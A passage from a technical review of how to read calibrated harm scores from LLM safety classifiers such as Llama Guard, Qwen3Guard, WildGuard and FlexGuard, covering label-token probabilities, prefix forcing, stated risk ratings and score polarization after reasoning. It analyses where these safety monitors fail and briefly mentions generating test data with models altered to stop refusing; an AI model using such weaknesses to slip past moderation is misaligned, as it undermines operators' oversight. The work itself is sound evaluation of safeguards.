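Praharaj and Kasundra tested the three probabilities on about 2,300 synthetic items and on BeaverTails, a public set of questions and answers with human harm labels. They generated the synthetic items with language models altered to stop refusing, and designed each item to violate at least two or three categories of Llama Guard 3's policy. Three language models then labelled the items, and Praharaj and Kasundra kept those where the labels from at least two models matched the intended categories. The table gives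 the area under the ROC curve, averaged over categories.

| Model | Data | Conditional | Joint | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | synthetic | 0.756 | 0.754 | 0.824 |
| Llama Guard 2 | BeaverTails | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.705 |
| Llama Guard 3 | synthetic | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.906 |
| Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | synthetic | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.934 |
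| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | BeaverTails | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0.809 |

The marginal probability ranks best in all six rows, including for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no special training for moderation. The conditional and joint columns are almost identical, probably because both cover only the labels in the greedy output. If every other label counts as zero, the ranking depends almost entirely on whether the guard wrote the label. In that case, the marginal probability helps mostly by giving a usable score to the labels the guard left out.

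The gain in F1 is smaller. Llama Guard 3's F1 rose from 0.701 with greedy decoding to 0.768 on the synthetic items, and from 0.418 to 0.449 on BeaverTails. For Llama 3.1 on BeaverTails, another uncertainty measure scored slightly higher than the marginal probability, at 0.426 against 0.424.

The synthetic data is probably the main limit the paper lists. Every synthetic item violates something, so those results measure how well a score distinguishes one kind of harm from another, not whether it separates harmful from harmless content. The agreement filter also removed many of the ambiguous cases, where a score is most useful. BeaverTails contains harmless answers, but it uses its own harm categories, which may explain part of the low F1. The other two limits are that the search covers only part of the tree and that each extra path requires more runs of the model, perhaps too many for real-time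 filtering.

### Cheaper scores for each category

Reading all the category probabilities at the position of the first category needs no search, but the scores then depend on the order in which the guard lists categories. In the two-category example, S3 gets a score of 0.40, or 0.28 after multiplying by the probability of "unsafe". If the guard learned to list categories in numerical order, the probability of S3 at the first position is roughly the probability that S3 applies and S1 doesn't.

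Outside moderation, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, found that the probabilities at the first label are a poor guide to later labels. They gave Llama 3 models ten worked examples and had them list the emotions or moral themes in short texts. At each step the models tended to put nearly all the probability on one label. On a set of tweets, in 48.1% to 69.2% of cases, depending on the model, the second most probable label at the first step was not the next one written. Labels often had a probability near zero one step before the models wrote them. Fine-tuning made the distributions more extreme, so the problem may be worse in fine-tuned guards.

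Their remedy that needs the least computation is to take the highest probability each label reaches at any step of the output, which only requires storing the probabilities from a normal run. For the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on moral themes, they measured the distance between the scores and the share of annotators who chose each label, summed over labels. The distance was 0.92 for this maximum, 1.07 for the written labels alone, and 1.85 for scores read at the first step. Because the maximum comes from a single generated output, it can miss a category that appears only in another output the model could have generated.

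Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each label avoids the order problem but requires one run per label. On the same data it did worse than the maximum, at 1.27. A natural version for guards is to put a single category in the policy and read the first token. Inan and colleagues computed Llama Guard's category scores this way, and they had trained the guard on policies with categories removed. Praharaj and Kasundra did not include this method in their comparison. For an operator who cares about only one or two categories, it is simpler than a search and probably the first thing to try.

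### Forcing the start of the output

Prefix forcing means adding the beginning of the expected output to the input, so that the next token must be the label. For Qwen3Guard, the caller appends "Safety:" and reads the logits of the three labels at the next position. The guard would have generated "Safety:" anyway with a probability near 1, so forcing it barely changes the label probabilities and saves the steps needed to generate it.

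Qwen3Guard emits a textual tag before its verdict, so its first-token logits are not meaningful for thresholding, but the probabilities of "Safe", "Unsafe" and "Controversial" are available one position after the tag. This answers an objection in *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a guard with an adjustable threshold on its first token and claims that Qwen3Guard lacks a comparable score because it emits textual tags.

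When a forced prefix contains a decision, the scores after it are conditional on that decision. Suppose the guard assigns a recipe a 0.01 probability of being unsafe. If the caller forces "unsafe" and a new line, the guard has to generate a category next and may assign S1 a probability of 0.80. This is the probability of S1 given that the content is unsafe, and a filter that used it alone would flag the recipe. Multiplying it by 0.01 gives 0.008, the joint probability that the guard generates "unsafe" and then S1.

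Combined with that multiplication, forcing prevents the worst fault of the tree search, which is that top-p pruning can remove the whole "unsafe" branch. The caller reads the probability of "unsafe" at the first token, starts the search after a forced "unsafe", and multiplies every total by that probability. For WildGuard's third line, the caller can force each of the four combinations of "yes" and "no" on the first two lines, read the probability of the third answer after each, and sum the four results, weighted by the probability of their prefixes. The sum is the exact marginal as long as "N/A" and other stray answers have negligible probability.

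A guard that answers one question at a time gives a cleaner score, but it could be less accurate on responses. Rao and colleagues trained single-question versions of WildGuard on the same data. On public benchmarks of harmful responses, these versions had an average F1 of 76.4%, compared with 82.4% for the three-answer model. For harmful prompts, the two scored nearly the same, at 86.0% and 86.1%.

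The prefix has to end where a token ends. Many tokenizers treat " Unsafe", with its leading space, as one token, so a forced prefix that ends in a space creates a context that rarely appeared in the model's training. Labels can also span several tokens. Llama Guard 3's tokenizer splits "S1" into "S" and "1", and Praharaj and Kasundra use the probability of the "1". The probability of a label is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. The first piece alone is a good approximation if no other allowed label starts with it, so it doesn't work for "S1" and "S3", which share the "S".

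### Scores from three levels

The three label probabilities can be turned into a harm score in several ways. For Qwen3Guard, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) uses the probability of "Unsafe" in its main results and the sum of the "Unsafe" and "Controversial" probabilities in a strict variant. Another option is to drop "Controversial" and renormalize over the other two labels. Two invented cases show how much the choice matters.

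| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Unsafe" | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "Controversial" | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "Safe" | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Score: "Unsafe" only | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Score: "Unsafe" plus "Controversial" | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Score: "Controversial" dropped | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Case B ranks higher on the first score, and case A ranks higher on the other two. Changing the threshold doesn't change either ranking, so an operator has to choose the score before tuning the threshold.

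The right choice depends on the policy behind the labels. Zhao and colleagues evaluate the written labels in a strict mode, which counts "Controversial" as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. For the 8-billion-parameter model, strict mode had the higher F1 on Aegis prompts, 91.4% against 76.0%, while loose mode scored higher on ToxicChat, 82.8% against 68.9%. The paper's average of 90.0% over seven English prompt benchmarks uses the better mode for each benchmark, which an operator could identify only with labelled data. Using either mode throughout gives about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% the paper reports for PolyGuard, an older guard with two levels.

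Applying a threshold to the sum of the "Unsafe" and "Controversial" probabilities can also give a different result from strict mode. If those two labels each have a probability of 0.30 and "Safe" has 0.40, the guard writes "Safe" and the message passes in both modes. The strict score is the sum, 0.60, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the message. Published F1 values for the two modes therefore don't apply to thresholds on the scores.

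The way the Qwen team made the middle label suggests a compromise. They trained pairs of models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, had them label data they had not seen, and marked an item "Controversial" when the two predictions conflicted. The label thus covers cases near the boundary, some of which a given operator will consider harmful. If the operator's annotators judge a share w of the controversial cases to be violations, a reasonable score is

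score = p("Unsafe") + w × p("Controversial")

With w = 0.5, case A scores 0.525 and case B scores 0.425. Setting w to 0 gives the loose score, and setting it to 1 gives the strict score. A few hundred labelled controversial cases from the operator's traffic would be enough for a rough estimate of w, but the resulting score is a probability of harm only if the three label probabilities are calibrated.

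## Asking the model to state a risk rating

All the scores described so far depend on token probabilities. An operator without access to those probabilities can ask the model to write a number next to its verdict, as in "Unsafe, 90". This works with any interface that returns text. But the meaning of the number depends on how the prompt asks for it, and a model may give the same number to many different texts.

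### Confidence or severity

A prompt can ask how sure the model is of its verdict or how severe the risk is, and either answer may be a number from 0 to 100. If the model states its confidence in a "safe" verdict, the software has to subtract that number from 100 before dividing by 100 to get a harm score, so "Safe, 92" becomes 0.08. A severity rating already rises with harm and only needs dividing by 100, so a severity of 8 also becomes 0.08. Using the wrong conversion for either answer gives a harmless message a score of 0.92.

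Chegini and colleagues asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, where 0 means no confidence that the classification is correct and 100 means absolute certainty. Their prompt includes two sample answers, "Safe" with a confidence of 92 and "Unsafe" with a confidence of 15. If the number is a probability, the second answer contradicts itself. With only two options, a 15% chance that "Unsafe" is correct means an 85% chance that "Safe" is, so the answer should have been "Safe" with a confidence of 85.

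Another reading avoids the contradiction. "No confidence" could mean a coin toss, so that 0 stands for a 50% chance of being right and 100 for certainty. The harm score is then 0.5 + c/200 after "unsafe" and 0.5 − c/200 after "safe". The two readings put the same pair of answers in opposite orders:

| Reading of the number | "Unsafe, 15" | "Safe, 60" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the verdict is right | 0.15 | 0.40 |
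| Certainty beyond a coin toss | 0.575 | 0.20 |

Chegini and colleagues report that they parsed the confidence value but don't explain how they converted it to a score. They almost certainly reversed the number for "safe" verdicts, because the resulting scores ranked texts much as the label-token probabilities did. Without the reversal, the most confident "safe" verdicts would have ranked at the top alongside the most confident "unsafe" ones. It is unknown how they handled an "unsafe" verdict with a confidence below 50.

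An operator can ask the model for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the text violates the policy. The software can use this number directly as the risk score and derive the verdict from it. If the operator has to ask for confidence in a verdict instead, the prompt should restrict the answer to between 50 and 100, and the software should treat anything lower as an error.

### Label tokens against stated confidence

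Chegini and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model that isn't a dedicated guard. They compared a score taken from the probabilities of the label tokens with the confidence the model wrote, using the same prompt for both. They ran the model once with its usual reasoning and once with the reasoning suppressed. The table gives recall at 1% false positives, in percent, with averages weighted by test set size.

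| Test set | Label token, no reasoning | Stated, no reasoning | Label token, reasoning | Stated, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 39.7 | 4.7 | 31.5 | 0.0 |
| BeaverTails | 20.0 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| HarmBench | 10.6 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 23.2 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 29.0 |
| SafeRLHF | 7.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| ToxicChat | 46.8 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 28.3 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 54.1 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 36.6 |
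| WildGuard, responses | 21.1 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 7.2 |
| XSTest | 94.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 42.3 |
| Average | 30.6 | 10.0 | 16.8 | 15.5 |

Without reasoning, the label-token score is better on all nine sets, and the stated confidence catches nothing on five of them. With reasoning, the averages are nearly equal, mostly because the label-token score gets worse. The stated confidence then does better on three sets, including OpenAI Moderation by a wide margin, but still catches nothing on four.

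Despite these results, the two scores rank the texts similarly. Their Spearman correlation, which compares positions in two rankings and equals 1 when the order is identical, averages 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. On HarmBench without reasoning, the correlation is 0.91, yet recall is 10.6% for one score and zero for the other. This is possible because recall at 1% false positives depends only on the top of the ranking, whereas the correlation covers all of it.

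### Ties at the top of the scale

Chegini and colleagues suggest that the low recall occurs because the stated scores take few distinct values. An invented test set with 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts shows how this would happen.

| Stated harm score | Harmful texts | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.85 or lower | 40 | 930 |

With a 1% limit on false positives, the operator can flag at most 10 of the 1,000 harmless texts. A threshold of 0.95 flags 30, and any higher threshold flags nothing, so recall is zero even though 80% of the texts rated 0.95 are harmful. If the limit were 3%, recall would be 120/200 = 60%.

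Now suppose the label-token probabilities of the same 150 texts range from 0.970 to 0.999. If 80 harmful and 10 harmless texts score above 0.990, a threshold of 0.990 gives 40% recall at exactly 1% false positives. The two scores can put the same texts in the top group and still give very different recall, because only the label-token probability ranks the texts within that group.

The problem is worse on small test sets. With 200 harmless texts, the limit is two false positives, so three harmless texts at the highest stated value are enough to reduce recall to zero. Recall falls to zero partly because every text with the same score gets the same decision. Flagging a random third of the top group would catch about 40 harmful texts and 10 harmless ones, for a recall of 20%, but few operators would want to block messages at random. If token probabilities are available, a better way to split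 the tied texts is to sort them by label-token probability.

Ties are a plausible explanation, but Chegini and colleagues don't report how many distinct values the model used. A recall of zero could also mean that a few harmless texts scored above every harmful one. Asking for a finer scale, such as 0 to 1,000, would help only if the model used the additional values.

### When a stated rating is good enough

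Hu recorded both the label-token probability and a stated confidence from 1 to 10 for general-purpose models. The stated confidence was better calibrated for every model, despite its coarser scale. This is consistent with the low recall in the QwQ-32B experiment. In the invented example, replacing 0.95 with 0.80 would make the top group perfectly calibrated, but the 150 texts would still be tied, so recall at 1% false positives would still be zero.

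Hu compares stated confidence with the uncorrected label-token probability, but fitting a temperature made that probability much better calibrated too. An operator with labelled data and access to token probabilities therefore has less reason to prefer a stated confidence. An operator without token probabilities can still use labelled data to correct a stated confidence, by replacing each stated value with the fraction of texts given that value that were harmful. With only ten or so values in use, a few hundred labelled texts may be enough to correct the common ones.

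Asking for a rating is the only option when a model's interface hides the probabilities of the option tokens. This was the case for gpt-5.4-mini, one of the models in Hu's benchmark, so Hu could report only its verdict and its stated confidence. General-purpose models usually give a usable answer, and all but 2 of Hu's 8,388 outputs could be parsed. A stated rating is also easy for a human reviewer to read, but a reviewer who sees "95" may reasonably assume that 95% of such cases are harmful, which may not be true.

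A dedicated guard fine-tuned to write only "safe" or "unsafe" has not been trained to write risk ratings, so there is little reason to trust a rating it produces on request.

### FlexGuard, a guard trained to write a rating

Developers can train a guard to write risk ratings. Yin's *BingoGuard* used severity levels to train a guard. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) later trained an 8-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen3, to write a whole number from 0 to 100. The model first writes its reasoning in eight steps, then a category of harm, then the number.

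The rubric divides the scale into five tiers: benign (0–20), low (21–40), moderate (41–60), high (61–80) and extreme (81–100). It describes the tiers separately for seven categories. For violence in a user's prompt, stating a wish to hurt someone without mentioning a method is moderate, asking about specific tools, times or places is high, and asking for a complete guide is extreme.

The training texts came from two public datasets with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels, so Ding and colleagues had to create the target scores:

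1. They gave each text and the rubric to a commercial language model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, which wrote a category, a score and a justification. They had chosen it from three candidates because it agreed most often with human annotators on 1,000 texts.
2. They adjusted each score to fit the dataset's label. If the label was "safe", they multiplied the score by 0.4, which put it between 0 and 40. If the label was "unsafe", they multiplied it by 0.6 and added 40, which put it between 40 and 100.
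3. They sampled the texts so that all five tiers were equally common.

A raw score of 70 becomes 28 for a text labelled safe and 82 for one labelled unsafe. The adjustment is meant to correct Doubao's occasional errors, but it also moves texts on which Doubao and the dataset didn't really disagree. A raw score of 30, in the low tier, becomes either 12 (benign) or 58 (moderate), and no text that Doubao rated as low risk stays in the low tier. After the adjustment, almost all the texts in that tier are ones that Doubao rated above 52 and the dataset labelled safe. Agreement with the human annotators still rose slightly, from 69.9% to 72.1% on prompts and from 63.2% to 65.1% on responses.

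Training had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce the justifications, categories and scores. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight outputs for each text and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward is 1 for the right category and −1 for a wrong one, plus

2 − 4 × |written score − target| / (largest possible error for that target)

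For a target of 80, the largest possible error is 80, so a rating of 60 earns 2 − 4 × 20/80 = 1. For a target of 50, the largest possible error is 50, so the same error of 20 earns 0.4. This reward gives partial credit for a close rating, unlike a reward for the right verdict.

An operator can then choose the threshold to suit the policy. Ding and colleagues define a strict policy that allows only benign content, a moderate one that also allows low-risk content, and a loose one that allows everything up to moderate risk. The default thresholds are 20, 40 and 60, respectively. FlexGuard flags scores equal to the threshold, so the strict policy blocks a score of exactly 20, which the rubric counts as benign. This could matter if the model favours round numbers. Alternatively, the operator can try every threshold on a small labelled set and keep the one with the highest F1.

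### How well FlexGuard's ratings work

Ding and colleagues tested the guard on FlexBench, their benchmark of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses with human-checked severity tiers. Half the items are benign, and each of the other tiers makes up an eighth. The table gives F1 in percent, and its last row is calculated for a guard that flags everything.

| Guard | Prompts: strict | Moderate | Loose | Responses: strict | Moderate | Loose |
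|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, default thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 |
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, tuned thresholds | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5, policy in the prompt | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Flag everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

FlexGuard's clearest advantage is on prompts under the loose policy, where it beats Qwen3Guard by 11 points. Qwen3Guard was trained to detect where content becomes unsafe or controversial, so its label probabilities may not distinguish a moderate violation from an extreme one. Any guard is expected to perform somewhat worse under the loose policy than under the strict one, because the share of harmful items falls from 50% to 25%.

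However, the comparison favours FlexGuard in several ways. The rubric prompts that produced its training targets also produced the first draft of FlexBench's labels, which human annotators then corrected. As printed in the paper, GPT-5's instructions give the same decision rule for user prompts under the strict and moderate policies, and the same rule for responses under the moderate and loose ones. The tuned results for WildGuard also seem to contain an error. Its F1 on responses under the moderate policy is 54.5%, exactly what flagging everything would give, while its ordinary verdicts score 77.5%.

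FlexGuard's advantage mostly disappears on public benchmarks with ordinary safe and unsafe labels. Its average F1 is 84.0% on prompts, compared with 84.4% for BingoGuard, and 88.3% on responses, compared with 87.6% for Qwen3Guard in loose mode. Training on severity therefore seems useful mainly to an operator whose policy differs from the one used to create a guard's labels.

Tests of FlexGuard with parts of its training removed indicate that a numerical output has little value unless the training targets distinguish degrees of severity. One version learned from random scores that averaged 20 for safe texts and 80 for unsafe ones, so its targets contained no information beyond the label. Its average F1 on FlexBench prompts was 64.6%, about the same as the 64.3% of a version trained only on the two labels. Supervised training on the adjusted Doubao scores reached 77.9%, and reinforcement learning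 raised this to 81.8%. When the reward covered only the category, F1 fell to 69.7%.

### FlexGuard's number is a severity score

Ding and colleagues call the score "calibrated" because they adjusted the targets to fit the binary labels. They don't test whether 70% of texts that score 70 are violations, and the rubric gives no reason to expect that they would be, because a score of 70 means only that the content belongs in the high-risk tier.

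The probability of a violation at a given score depends on the policy. Of the texts that score 60, perhaps 95% would violate the strict policy but only 30% would violate the loose one. An operator can estimate these shares for each policy from labelled examples.

A severity score also can't show how uncertain a case is. A score of 50 might go to a message that is certainly a moderate insult, or to one that is either a harmless joke or a serious threat, depending on facts the guard doesn't have. A reviewer should see the ambiguous message first. The rubric prompt for user messages asked Doubao for a separate confidence between 0 and 1, but FlexGuard's output has no such field.

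### Averaging over the rating tokens

If token probabilities are available, a weighted mean can break the ties between stated ratings. The prompt asks for a rating on a short scale, such as 1 to 5, and the software reads the probability of each digit at the position where the rating is due. The score is

mean rating = (1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅) / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅)

Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Here are four invented texts:

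| Text | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p₅ | Rating written | Mean rating | Probability of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.20 | 0.90 |
| B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.65 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 5 | 3.20 | 0.55 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 3 | 3.20 | 0.20 |

The model writes 4 for both A and B, but the mean ranks A higher. C and D have the same mean, but C is probably either harmless or extreme, while D is probably in the middle. The last column separates them. It is also the more useful harm score if the policy forbids everything rated 4 or above, because it then estimates the probability of a violation.

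Ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 are harder to average. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the software has to get the probabilities of the digits that could follow each first digit. Reading only the first digit would group 100 with the teens, because both start with "1".

Averaging requires token probabilities, so it loses the main advantage of stated ratings, which work without them. An operator who has token probabilities and wants only a probability of harm can read it directly from the label token. The weighted mean is more useful for severity, because a safe or unsafe label provides too little detail.

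Using the probabilities of the score tokens would probably add little to FlexGuard. In the sample output that Ding and colleagues print, the reasoning already contains the sum "80+8+3+3=94", and the guard then writes 94 as its score. Once the total is in the text, the guard probably puts nearly all the probability on repeating it. The sum also isn't fully reliable, because it starts from 80, which isn't one of the rubric's starting values (10, 30, 50, 70 and 90).

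## Reading a score after the model has reasoned

FlexGuard's rating mostly repeats a sum already in its reasoning, and a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict written after reasoning has the same weakness. The reasoning trace usually makes the label clear before the guard writes it. The label token's probability therefore mainly measures how well the label fits the trace, and gives much less information about how doubtful the case is.

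### One trace, one score

A guard that answers at once gives p(unsafe | content). A guard that reasons first gives p(unsafe | content, trace), where the trace is the one it happened to write. The chance that a reasoning run ends in "unsafe" is an average over all the traces the guard could have written:

p(run ends in "unsafe" | content) = sum over traces of p(trace | content) × p(unsafe | content, trace)

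When a user asks how long a body needs to decompose in a sealed barrel, 60% of a guard's reasoning traces might end with the conclusion that the user is hiding a crime, and 40% with the conclusion that the user is writing a novel. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.99 after the first kind of trace and 0.01 after the second, the overall chance of an "unsafe" verdict is 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.598, a sensible score for a borderline case. But a single run returns either 0.99 or 0.01, and a plain request for bomb-making instructions would also get 0.99. Estimating the average over traces requires sampling many of them.

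Even a short trace can have this effect. In the prompt that Chegini and colleagues used for ordinary language models, the sample reasoning for an unsafe case is a single sentence: "This prompt requests instructions for illegal or harmful activities." After that sentence, only one label makes sense. Whether the score is 0.995 or 0.999 probably depends on how firmly the conclusion is worded.

### Nine models with and without reasoning

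Chegini and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning by running nine models with and without it. Five were ordinary language models (two sizes of Llama-3 and three of Qwen2.5), and three were models that reason by default (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1). The last was a Llama-3-8B that they fine-tuned on about 128,000 examples, each with a reasoning trace, from GuardReasoner, an earlier guard model that reasons before giving its verdict.

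Four of the nine safety test sets contain prompts (ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, Aegis and one part of WildGuard), and five contain responses (HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest and the other part of WildGuard).

To get a score without reasoning, the software added the start of a JSON answer to the input, stopping just before the label, and took the logits of "Safe" and "Unsafe". For models that reason by default, it also put an empty reasoning block at the start of the output to suppress the reasoning trace. To get a score with reasoning, the software let the model write its trace, then added the classification field and took the same two logits. In both cases, it renormalized the scores over the two labels.

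The table gives averages in percent, weighted by test set size. Accuracy uses a threshold of 0.5, and recall is measured at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall, no reasoning | Recall, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 54.5 | 65.8 | 21.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 80.0 | 77.7 | 31.8 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6 | 78.9 | 33.5 | 21.7 |
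| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4 | 81.9 | 32.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5 | 81.8 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| K2-Think | 81.7 | 82.4 | 39.8 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 81.9 | 80.2 | 39.9 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned | 76.9 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 |

Reasoning lowers average recall for all nine models. It raises accuracy for seven, though often by less than a point. Recall does rise on some individual test sets. For example, Qwen2.5 14B caught 28.9% of the harmful responses in HarmBench with reasoning and 13.2% without.

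The two Llama-3 8B rows suggest that training on traces does more harm than reasoning itself. Before fine-tuning, reasoning lowered the model's recall by only 2.3 points. Afterwards it lowered recall by 26.2 points, because fine-tuning improved recall without reasoning and more than halved it with reasoning.

For the fine-tuned model, the relative gap in recall with and without reasoning is widest under the strictest false-positive limits. At 0.1% false positives, recall is 19.8% without reasoning and 3.7% with it. At 5%, recall is 62.6% without reasoning and 46.0% with it, though on Aegis and the WildGuard responses it is already higher with reasoning.

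With reasoning, accuracy rose on six test sets but fell on SafeRLHF, HarmBench and XSTest, dropping from 95.7% to 84.8% on XSTest. The largest gain was on OpenAI Moderation, from 66.6% to 81.4%, but the area under the ROC curve there was higher without reasoning, at 0.950 against 0.921. The model without reasoning was therefore ranking the prompts well, and its accuracy was low because 0.5 was a bad threshold for its scores. An operator with some labelled examples could have recovered much of the difference by moving the threshold.

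The comparison may also understate how well a guard can do without reasoning. Chegini and colleagues describe only one fine-tuned safety model, which was trained on examples with reasoning traces, so they apparently got their no-reasoning results by making that model skip its usual reasoning. A model trained to answer directly might have been more accurate.

### How the scores become extreme

When the fine-tuned model reasons, its scores cluster below 0.1 and above 0.9, whereas without reasoning many lie between 0.3 and 0.7, including scores for cases it gets wrong. The extreme scores aren't a problem at the default threshold, but they make it hard to set a stricter one. With reasoning, the model flags 15.3% of harmless cases by default. To reduce that rate to 1%, the operator has to exclude more than nine in ten of those false positives, but their scores are nearly the same as those of the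 harmful cases.

When a model reasons before scoring, a small change in the allowed false positive rate can greatly change how many harmful responses it catches. On XSTest, QwQ-32B with reasoning catches 25.6% of harmful responses at a 1% false positive rate and 92.3% at 3%. A few harmless responses scored as almost certainly harmful are enough to cause this gap.

Chegini and colleagues tested whether the reasoning trace itself pushes the score to the extremes by cutting the trace off after every token. At each cut, they added the start of the answer and read the probability of "unsafe". In one example, Llama-3 8B without fine-tuning judged a harmless prompt from ToxicChat, and the probability of "unsafe" climbed from 9% at the start of the trace to 99% at the end. Averaged over false positives, the probability rises in the same way for several models.

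Those averages have a selection problem, because a false positive is by definition a case that ends above 0.5. A rising curve over such cases doesn't show that reasoning produces more errors than it removes. In a separate count for Llama-3 8B, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe examples without reasoning. Reasoning cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged 63 others, which cut the total by more than half, to 453. The remaining false positives were hard to distinguish from real violations by score.

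*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark on scientific questions, distinguishes overconfidence, where scores are too high, from polarization, where they collapse to the ends of the scale. An operator can correct overconfidence with a temperature as long as the scores still rank the cases, but a temperature can't restore a ranking that the scores have lost. In the benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 lessened polarization while gpt-oss and Magistral reproduced it, which suggests that the effect depends on how developers train a model to reason. That explanation comes from comparing finished models, not from changing one training step at a time.

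### Averaging the two scores

As a simple remedy, Chegini and colleagues propose running the model with and without reasoning and averaging the two scores with equal weight. Four invented cases show how averaging changes the result when the score after reasoning is close to 0 or 1.

| Case | Label | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
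| B | harmless | 0.999 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| C | harmful | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| D | harmless | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The average separates A from B, which reasoning alone can't do. It is about 0.5 or more for every case the reasoning run flags and about 0.5 or less for every case it passes, so it ranks cases first by the verdict after reasoning and then, within each group, by the score without reasoning. Averaging therefore doesn't correct the reasoning run's misses. Case C ranks below B, even though the score without reasoning had them in the right order.

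The results discussed in the main text are for hallucination detection, where a model checks whether an answer agrees with the documents supplied with it. Reasoning helps a great deal on CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19. At a 1% false-positive rate, QwQ-32B reaches 70.6% recall with reasoning, 26.6% without it, and 79.2% with the average. With reasoning, its default verdicts have a false-positive rate of only 2.4%, so the threshold doesn't have to move far to reach 1%.

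The appendix's averaging results for safety, which cover the five ordinary language models, are less impressive. Compared with the direct score, averaging changed recall at 1% false positives by between −3.1 and +1.3 points. Accuracy was close to or above that of the better mode. The appendix has no averaging results for QwQ-32B, K2-Think, the DeepSeek model or the fine-tuned guard, whose recall each fell by more than 17 points with reasoning.

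Prompting the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain also recovered part of the loss. Recall on ToxicChat with reasoning rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction did little to improve the direct scores, but they remained better overall.

Developers can also train the direct score of a model that reasons. *GuardianBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks for robots and other embodied systems, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write a rationale and a verdict, and adds a second loss to train the direct score. This loss is binary cross-entropy on the difference between the log-probabilities of the "Unsafe" and "Safe" labels, read under a fixed template without giving the model a reference rationale. The method adds no computation when the model is in use. It could give a guard a direct score that doesn't depend on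 skipping the rationale the model has learned to write.

### Two guards that skip the reasoning

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports the most extreme polarization figure. It tests GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a reasoning guard for text and images, and finds that 99.8% of its verdict-token scores were at zero or one. Na doesn't specify how close to zero or one a score had to be to count. The experiments ran in bfloat16, so rounding may have created some of the ties.

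Na's alternative, ResponseGuard, has 2 billion parameters and writes no text. It turns the request, the response and any image into one vector, then compares that vector with a small set of learned reference vectors for safe content and another for harmful content. The harm score is the sigmoid of the difference between the two similarities. Na trained it on the reasoning guard's data, about 123,000 examples, after removing the reasoning traces.

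ResponseGuard's calibration error is 4.3%, and fitting one temperature reduces it to 1.5%. Na gives no calibration error for the reasoning guard, so the two guards can't be compared on that measure. The direct score is useful for choosing which cases to send to a reviewer. Setting aside the half of cases with the lowest confidence reduces ResponseGuard's error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%.

Neither design is clearly more accurate. On responses, ResponseGuard's average F1 is 77.3%, against 76.6% for the reasoning guard. On prompts, the reasoning guard leads by 78.7% to 75.9%, mostly because of two sets of images. ResponseGuard is much faster, with a median of 68 milliseconds per verdict, against about 10 seconds for the reasoning guard. However, the guards differ in base model and training objective, and the test covers only one reasoning guard and one family of benchmarks.

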